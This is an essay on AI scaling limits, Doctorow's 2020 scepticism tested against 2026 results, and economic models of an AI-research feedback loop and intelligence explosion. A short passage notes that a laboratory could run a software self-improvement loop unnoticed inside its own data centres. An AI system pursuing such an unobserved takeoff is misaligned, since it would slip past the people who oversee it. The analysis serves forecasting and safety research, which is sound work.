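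The gap looks especially large when agents must succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent can therefore have a horizon of hours at one required success rate and minutes at a higher one. Naam discusses the objection that some of the assigned tasks may have been impossible, and a few impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon a great deal. Still, his comparison is a strong reason not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour benchmark horizon can replace an employee for 27 hours.

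### Engines, horses and office questions

*Horses*, a December 2025 essay by Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that engines improved steadily but displaced horses suddenly. Conffab reproduces this argument. Jones also gives an example from Anthropic, where employees used to answer one another's technical questions. Claude's share of the answers rose sharply from October 2024, and by early 2025 it was answering more of the questions than people were.

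Customers choosing between two ways to do a job care which is better value, so when the two are nearly equal, a small improvement in one can make many customers switch. An engine that improves 20% a decade takes about 11 years to go from 10% worse than a horse to 10% better. Something that doubles every 131 days takes about five weeks. Horses still took decades to disappear because people had to buy the engines and build the roads, but it is easier to start sending office questions to an AI instead of a colleague.

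Jones chose cases in which the new technology had already overtaken the old one. Batteries also improved throughout the twentieth century, but electric cars remained rare compared with petrol cars for nearly all of it. We can't tell from steady improvement alone what level a technology must reach to equal its rival, or whether the improvement will last long enough to reach it. Answering colleagues' questions is also only one part of a researcher's job, so Claude could take it over completely without being able to replace the researcher.

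### Data, power and money

Whether AI crosses further thresholds depends partly on how long companies can keep scaling. The supply of text is the clearest limit on pre-training. By DeepMind's original estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases this limit, but mostly for tasks that a program can check.

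Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. Epoch later projected that the first AI data centres drawing a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would open in 2026. If the scaling law held that far, a run of that size would remove about 90% of the error that scaling could still remove from Chinchilla. But with Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size, it would also need some 800 trillion tokens, far more than all public human-written text.

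Money may run short first. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in. Not all of this money goes into AI training, and compute can grow faster than spending because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. But spending can't keep growing by 80% a year for long.

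### A threshold is not a feedback loop

Scaling alone can therefore take models past thresholds in ability, and it probably already has. Falling error rates can make long tasks feasible within one or two model generations, and AI can take over a job quickly once it does the work better or more cheaply. This counts against the horse-breeding analogy, in which steady improvement only ever produces a slightly better horse.

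Scaling alone does not produce self-sustaining acceleration. In the Chinchilla formula, a lower loss does not increase the model's size (N) or its training data (D). Somebody has to pay for each tenfold increase in compute, and each one removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains shrink. Better models can earn money to buy more chips, but that feedback depends on customers, factories and power stations.

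The time horizons don't show runaway growth either. In its original study, METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The exponential fitted much better for models up to March 2025. The faster doubling since then could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, or the effect of a new training method that companies could scale up quickly because they had started at such a small scale.

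Scaling could start a runaway only indirectly, by making models good enough at AI research to improve their successors. Davidson separately estimates when AI will be able to do all the work of AI research and how likely an intelligence explosion is. After seeing METR's evidence on AI research at Anthropic this November, he greatly shortened his timeline for the first but raised his probability of the second only moderately, because a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back even a fully automated laboratory.

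## What have language models done since the analogy was made?

Doctorow didn't offer his 2020 columns as a forecast and set no dates, but his argument can be checked against the six years of results since then. If better statistics can't lead to some ability, nobody should have reached that ability by improving statistical programs. In the November column, Doctorow wrote that such improvements would not yield "understanding and synthesis", and that a program with no idea of causes "can't know when it's making a mistake".

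Doctorow's own examples are poor tests. One is the wink that puzzled Clifford Geertz, who understood people well and still had to ask. In another, physicists modelled the spread of coronavirus at Albion College in Michigan and put the worst case at 100 infections. There were soon more than 700, because the model left out student parties. Doctorow gave no source for this story, and a reader who looked for one couldn't find it. The physicists presumably knew that students have parties, so the story isn't evidence about what machines can comprehend. A fairer test would hold machines and human experts to the same standard.

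### Comprehension

Melanie Mitchell offers a usable standard for understanding in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. Some students memorise a textbook problem and its solution, then fail when the teacher changes the problem slightly. Mitchell calls this performance without competence. A system that understands the problem should be able to solve the changed version too.

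*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this test. It collected 50 research calculations with unpublished answers from specialists in theoretical physics. Contributors often altered a calculation from one of their own recent papers so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem concerns black strings, which are stretched-out relatives of black holes, in four dimensions, whereas the published paper covered five. A solver has to rework the equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. The problem took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

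All the agents could write and run code. The table shows how many of the 50 problems each one solved with and without access to the web.

| Agent | With web search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the mistake you would expect from Doctorow's account of statistical inference. GPT-6 Astra and Opus adapted the formulas correctly, but on another problem Opus made a similar mistake, using starting data from a published paper instead of the data in the question.

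Chandra and colleagues infer from the right-hand column that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. That would explain where the formulas came from, but not how a model altered them correctly for a case that wasn't in the literature. If comprehension is an ability, the best models comprehend a great deal of existing physics. The test doesn't show that the models are very original, because the researchers describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" ones, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques.

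### Synthesis

A reasonable standard for synthesis is combining known ideas into a result that experts wanted and didn't have. AI met this standard several times in 2026. In one case, it solved Paul Erdős's problem about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Strogatz told Mitchell that the solution joined two parts of mathematics in a way nobody had really tried, and that mathematicians would consider it an aesthetic high point if a person had done it.

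Mitchell agreed that it was creative, but it reminded her of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the new model had tried and how it identified the right one.

Larger results followed in the autumn. OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Claude then produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports was originally more than 250,000 pages long. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The first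 proof was correct, but most of it was evidently unnecessary.

Theoretical computer science changed almost as much. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster way to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, using a proof from an internal Anthropic model. The running time now grows as the length of the list to the power 1.9992 instead of 2. The speedup makes little practical difference, but many other results had assumed it was impossible. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

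Mitchell warns against being too easily impressed, and gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces. The horse failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell compares Hans to an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams. The system still did well when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions contained clues to the answers.

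This is a good reason to distrust many benchmarks, but not results on open problems. Hans needed someone in front of him who knew the answer, and nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The 2020 forecast about synthesis was wrong, at least in mathematics. In physics, however, Chandra and colleagues write that agents working alone have not made a notable breakthrough so far.

### Knowing when it is wrong

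A system that knows when it is wrong should catch its mistakes before somebody else does. The evidence here is mixed.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. This shows that Astra was accurate, but not that it could judge its own accuracy, because it had never seen the specialists' answers. Without web access, Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible. In both of its attempts at one problem, Opus made the same false statement about how quickly an infinite series converges.

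Similarly, Mitchell has found that a chatbot will write a coherent short story and then often fail in strange ways when she asks it questions about the story.

In mathematics and programming, developers have largely got round the problem with outside checks. A model can keep trying until the proof checker Lean accepts the whole proof, so the two together can detect errors. People also depend on outside checks, such as auditors reviewing accountants' work. But no program can check a legal strategy or a plan for a new hospital in this way, so the model has to rely on its own judgement. This part of Doctorow's forecast has held up best.

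### Paid work

The July column was about general AI, and the best single test of that is probably ordinary paid work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the index's freelance projects to a professional standard. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. About 60% of that rise came with the latest version of the model.

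Fable 5.2 would still disappoint the client on most projects. Mitchell also objects to judging AI by tasks, because a job is more than a series of separate tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, because AI would take over the work within five years. AI systems now beat doctors on tests of reading scans, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. This objection applies less to the Remote Labor Index than to exam questions, because the index uses whole pieces of work that somebody paid for. However, freelance projects come with a brief, so they don't test the ability to find out what needs doing, which is much of a permanent job.

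### Open-ended work

Physics shows the difference most clearly, because there are results for the same model on both kinds of test. For *FrontierPhysics* (Bingran You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent receives the sort of instructions a professor might give at the start of a project, but no method. It has to read the literature, plan the research, carry it out and write a paper.

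A program then checks the numerical results, and a second AI agent marks the paper against a list of requirements written by the physicist who did the original work. A model fails the task if it gets a number wrong or misses any requirement that is essential to the science, however good the rest is. The 22 models each made 168 attempts, three per task, and none passed more than 46. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 98% of the well-defined calculations in TheoPhysEval, therefore passed at most 27% of its attempts at these projects.

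The strict marking explains some of the gap. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 88% of the time would pass only 28% of its tasks. But Bingran You and colleagues also reviewed the attempts by hand and concluded that the main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, with gaps in knowledge and errors in execution mattering less. A defender of Doctorow could fairly say that rigour and intuition are a large part of what he meant by understanding.

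Chandra and colleagues noticed the same thing in their work with agents. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is still interesting, but agents aren't good at changing direction like this. When asked for new problems, they dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The researchers say these are impressions they can't quantify.

### Learning

People learn from far less material than language models do. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words before age thirteen. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on roughly 10,000 times as many words, and later models have used more.

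After training, a model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which means it can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles as it plays. But this learning normally lasts only as long as the session. Developers stop changing a model's parameters when they release it, so an agent that has spent a month on a company's accounts is no better at accounting at the end. It can keep written notes, which work well for facts, such as where a client files its invoices, but less well for skill or judgement.

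Letting a model's parameters change after release would be useful to an employer only if the model could also learn from few examples. If a new employee needs five corrections to break a bad habit and a model needs five hundred, no manager will have the patience to correct the model.

Both gaps may matter more to a company that uses AI than to one that builds it. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months. A laboratory that trains new models this often can use what it learned from the old ones in the next, so its models still learn, but in batches. The gaps would matter much more for a takeoff where a single running system improves itself from hour to hour.

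### What produced the gains

GPT-3 already existed when Doctorow wrote his columns, so it shows roughly what pre-training alone could do in 2020. Developers have since greatly scaled up pre-training and added to it in several ways.

Bigger pre-training probably supplied most of the knowledge, including the physics formulas that models can now recall. Training models to follow instructions, which *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates to 2022, mostly made existing abilities usable. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, along with long chains of thought, seems to have taught models to keep working through hard calculations and abandon approaches that fail.

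The largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, which suggests that reinforcement learning was important. But the training data could also explain the gains. Mitchell points out that people write down so much of mathematics and code that a model may have been trained on everything there is to know about them, which isn't true of everything to do with being human. Both explanations predict the gap between calculations and open-ended research, so the gap isn't evidence for one over the other.

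The effect of tools is easier to see, but only partly. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems on TheoPhysEval, and Opus's score didn't change. GLM did slightly worse, mostly because an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. Each agent took the test only once, so differences this small could be chance. The experiment also can't measure the value of writing and running code, because the agents could do that with or without web access.

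Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of prediction halved about every eight months. At that rate, six years of better methods have about the same effect as a 500-fold increase in compute. Even so, they concluded that the growth in compute had contributed more over the period.

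Their study covers only pre-training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques applied after pre-training, such as tool use and better prompting. Most of these improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Neither study measures the effect of reasoning models, which came later and probably mattered most for the proofs of 2026.

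No study could divide the credit exactly, because the parts depend on one another. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers, so the model must first find some. The algorithm can learn a lot from a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts, but almost nothing from one it solves once in 100 million. Reinforcement learning may have produced the ability to prove theorems, but only because pre-training had already brought the models close to it.

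### What is left of the forecast

This matters because a forecast can be wrong even when part of the argument for it is right. By GPT-4.5, scaling up pre-training alone had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and nobody has shown that it could have led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If newer methods produced most of the progress, Doctorow may have been right that a single method has a limit.

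It is harder to defend the forecast as he worded it. In July 2020, Doctorow wrote about "continuous improvements" to machine learning as a whole, which already included reinforcement learning, a well-known technique that DeepMind had used in AlphaGo four years earlier. His forecast about synthesis was wrong if "machine learning" covers everything the companies have done since. If the term covers only bigger text predictors, the forecast may have been right, but it didn't rule out anything that has happened.

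Mitchell, who was more cautious than Doctorow at the time, now says she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get this far. She still doesn't believe in superintelligence. If pure mathematics no longer needs people, she asks, will machines soon take over every other field, or is this like 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess and little followed elsewhere? She leans towards the second, and doesn't think solving all of Erdős's problems would put the average person's job at risk. The comparison seems too strong, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while the companies that produced this year's proofs sell general models that also write software and do freelance work. But she is right that success in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where nobody can check the answer.

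### Does general AI need a new paradigm?

Many sceptics now accept that language models are very capable but argue that general AI will need a new paradigm, a basic method as different from today's as language models were from what came before. This view is older than ChatGPT. One reader commented under Doctorow's July 2020 column that machine learning was "just a cul-de-sac" and that researchers would eventually go back to their earlier approaches with much faster computers.

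The best-known current sceptics still see a role for deep learning. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern neural networks, thinks general AI may well come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. The gaps in learning are the best evidence for this view, because if a system has to keep revising what it knows after release, more practice before release may never be enough.

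Scott Alexander, who wrote the post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that general AI could still arrive soon even if the sceptics are right. He uses Lindy's law, which puts the chance that something T years old will last at least another t years at T ÷ (T + t). The transformer is nine years old, so its chance of lasting another three years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a one-in-four chance of another advance as big within that time. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, and the same formula gives about a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within five years. Alexander notes that people who expect language models to be enough think general AI will take about that long.

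The formula supports the sceptics equally well. It also gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance as big as language models takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one as big as deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI will increasingly help them. He could be right, but his forecast would then depend mostly on his view of AI research and very little on Lindy's law.

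His other argument, which doesn't depend on the law, is that the data centres needed to scale up a new method now exist. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could apply it at full size almost immediately. If language models stop improving, he expects only a few confused months of searching for a replacement before progress continues from where it stopped. The point about data centres is strong, but the estimate of a few months is a guess, because it depends on somebody having already proposed the right method and on that method working well on chips bought for the old one.

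A trend can also end without hitting a technical barrier. Colin Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* (2026) retells Maciej Cegłowski's parable about aircraft. When Boeing was developing the 747, around 1965, aircraft had improved for so long that some people thought commercial space travel was close. The 747 was something of a side project to Boeing's main effort, a supersonic airliner, which the company cancelled in 1971. Passengers today fly no faster than they did on the first 747s, because although faster flight was possible, hardly anybody could make it profitable. Progress in AI could end the same way if models become good enough for most customers and nobody will pay for a much larger one. Companies that are increasing their spending by 80% a year clearly don't expect this yet.

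The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that people who expect superintelligence soon combine a view about the direction of AI with one about its speed and scale. The record since 2020 is strong evidence about direction, because improving these systems has produced abilities that Doctorow thought it never would produce. It is weaker evidence about speed, since human researchers found most of the new methods, one every few years. That could change if AI takes over the search for new methods. Mitchell's son, a doctoral student in machine learning, worries that there will be no research left for people to do by the time he finishes.

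## How could AI that does AI research set off a takeoff?

If scaling makes models good enough at AI research to improve their successors, a loop can start. The AI systems' research improves the software, which lets a laboratory run more and better AI systems on the same chips, and those systems find further improvements. I. J. Good outlined this loop in 1959, and economists have since put it into equations.

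"Software" here means everything in AI development except the chips, including training methods, network design, data and the code that runs the finished model. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers at once, and one of them finds a way to run the same model with half the computation. The laboratory can then run 2,000 AI researchers on the same chips.

A real laboratory could start with far more than 1,000. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on AI research tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. That estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level system would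 need no more compute to run than today's systems, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers.

### The standard model

Most analyses borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. For AI software it becomes:

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower λ means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements are to find as the software gets better.

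The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. It gives the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company hires. Once AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to S, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Substituting S for R makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, the extra researchers don't make up for the harder problems and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

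For example, suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r = 1.4, β is 0.71, and each doubling takes about 0.82 times as long as the one before. If r = 0.7, β is 1.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long.

| | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fifth | 5.4 months | 12 months | 39 months |
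| Tenth | 2.0 months | 12 months | 14.5 years |
| Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) | 4.8 years | 10 years | 53 years |

At r = 1.4, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about five years and seven months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. A formula can describe part of a process well and then stop applying, as the formula for exponential growth does when a population runs out of food.

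The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues average published estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, they find progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which the usual version of the model rules out. With the same r and λ = 1, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years.

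An r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. Millions of AI researchers might arrive almost at once and make progress ten times faster from the start. At r = 0.7, the first doubling would then take five weeks instead of a year. Growth would slow from there, but efficiency would still rise 32-fold in the first year.

The equation omits compute for experiments, tasks that only people can do, any minimum time for training a model and any limit to how good software can get. It also assumes that some number of worse researchers can match a better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if this were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

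### Estimates of r

A common objection to the loop is that ideas get harder to find. Researchers can remove duplicate text from the training data or correct the balance between model size and data only once, and the next gain takes more work. The model of the loop already includes this effect as β, so the dispute is over how large β is.

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, combines four estimates of efficiency growth. The most relevant one tracks how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. Together, the four estimates suggest that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year. Laboratory staff, the measure of research effort, has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these growth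 rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives r = 1.07.

Other researchers have measured different kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents a method, and its best-known result comes from chess programs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares several fields and concludes that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) bases its estimate on programs that recognise images. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also covers language models.

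| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

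Most central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates also share some weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

A bigger problem is that compute and the number of researchers both grew every year, so the historical record can't easily separate their effects. The forum comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms improved three- to fourfold a year while effective research labour grew 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If the labour produced the improvement, returns to research are very high, but if the hardware did, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would gain little from extra researchers.

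Some errors could make the model underestimate progress instead. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out progress made after pre-training. They also note that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If so, making AI researchers smarter could help more than the model predicts.

### Before AI does all the research

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to a laboratory where AI already does all the work. As long as people still do part of it, a better model adds less to total research effort, so the feedback loop is weaker.

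In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how strong it is now. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that, with r at about 1, progress would accelerate without more staff or compute if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

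They then compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI speeds up their work fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point.

That 9% is an average, though, and they think the return is rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised it by 19%, enough to pass the threshold. The calculation makes it unlikely that the loop sustained itself over the whole period, but provides little evidence about the newest models.

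### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on, either by designing better chips for existing factories or by helping to build more factories and better manufacturing equipment. These loops are slower than software ones because a new chip design must be manufactured and installed, whereas a laboratory can use a software improvement almost immediately. Ord estimates that one round takes months for better pre-training and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

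The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a hardware feedback loop in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. This ignores the time it takes to build factories, which involves physical steps that faster thinking doesn't speed up, such as waiting for concrete to set.

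But the hardware loops could help keep the software loop going, because more chips allow more experiments as well as more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, along with an economic loop in which higher output funds further research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5% of research automated elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. As with the simpler equation, the infinity mainly means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

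A sudden takeoff would have to start with software. A company could run the software loop unnoticed in data centres it already owns, but chip production requires land, electricity and years of visible construction, which people can oppose. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Do experiments need too much compute?

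AI researchers have to train models with a new method to find out whether it works. If the number of researchers doubles but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only half as many experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more thought. If σ is below 1, whichever of the two is scarcer eventually limits progress.

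Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their compute per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

In the first version, research depends on labour and total research compute. This gives σ = 2.58. When compute became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, so compute and labour are good substitutes.

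The second version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. In this version the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

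The 27 observations, one per company per year, aren't enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. The first estimate is somewhat uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a different measure of compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

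The choice of version makes a large difference to the forecast:

- If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1 and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, r has to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, the loop fades unless ideas get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI.

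Ho and Whitfill considered the middle case. Using laboratory figures, they found that accounting for compute cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson replies to this objection. He considers a σ of about 0.83, which makes compute a real bottleneck. Even unlimited superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would still fit a month's progress into a day. A compute bottleneck can stop growth from accelerating forever and still allow a takeoff too fast for institutions to keep up with.

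A commenter on the post also argued that the ratio of compute to researchers has changed enormously, so if a laboratory needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, a shortage of one should already have stopped progress. Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the bottleneck objection, but less so against the version about near-frontier experiments.

That version has some independent support. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A lab that tested ideas only on small models could miss the next invention like it.

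The best way around the problem would be to predict large results from small experiments, as researchers already do with scaling laws. If a researcher can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. However, if skill at extrapolating stays fixed, the gain happens only once. The loop in Whitfill and Wu's second version would keep going only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating.

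### Does the slowest step set the pace?

Compute is one example of a general problem. If a project has many necessary parts and AI speeds up only some of them, the others take up a growing share of the time. Suppose two processes each use half of a laboratory's training compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training each model then takes 50.5% as much compute as before, so the laboratory can train almost twice as many models. If that process became a million times more efficient instead, each model would still need just over 50% as much compute.

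Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls on the rest. Some of the easy targets also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly predicts that AI will become much better than people at writing code, while the software around it still faces most of the same constraints.

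A bottleneck may not last, though, because AI can take over the slow tasks too. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. For growth to accelerate, AI has to take over new tasks quickly and also become more efficient at the ones it already does. Efficiency gains alone would leave research waiting for people, while a laboratory whose AI only took over more tasks would have to spread the same chips over more work.

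To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's test tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. He then runs the model 200,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Growth accelerates | 49% |
| Only efficiency improves too slowly | 37% |
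| Only the takeover of new tasks is too slow | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could lower the figure. The model also relies on METR's tasks, and AI might take over ordinary research more slowly. The more useful result is that in 80% of runs, progress was limited more by how quickly AI became more efficient than by tasks only humans can do.

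### How long does each round take?

A laboratory has to finish training a model before the model can do any research, and a large training run can take three months or more. The standard equation leaves out this delay. It treats progress as continuous, with every small improvement immediately helping to find the next.

Ord shows that if every round of the loop takes at least some fixed time, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For efficiency to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter, towards zero.

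In the example with r = 1.4, the eighth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run. If each new model were twice as efficient as the last and training still took three months, growth would stop accelerating there, but efficiency would still rise 16-fold a year. Ord thinks something like this is plausible, with progress speeding up as machines replace people in the research process, settling at a fast but steady rate, and then levelling off.

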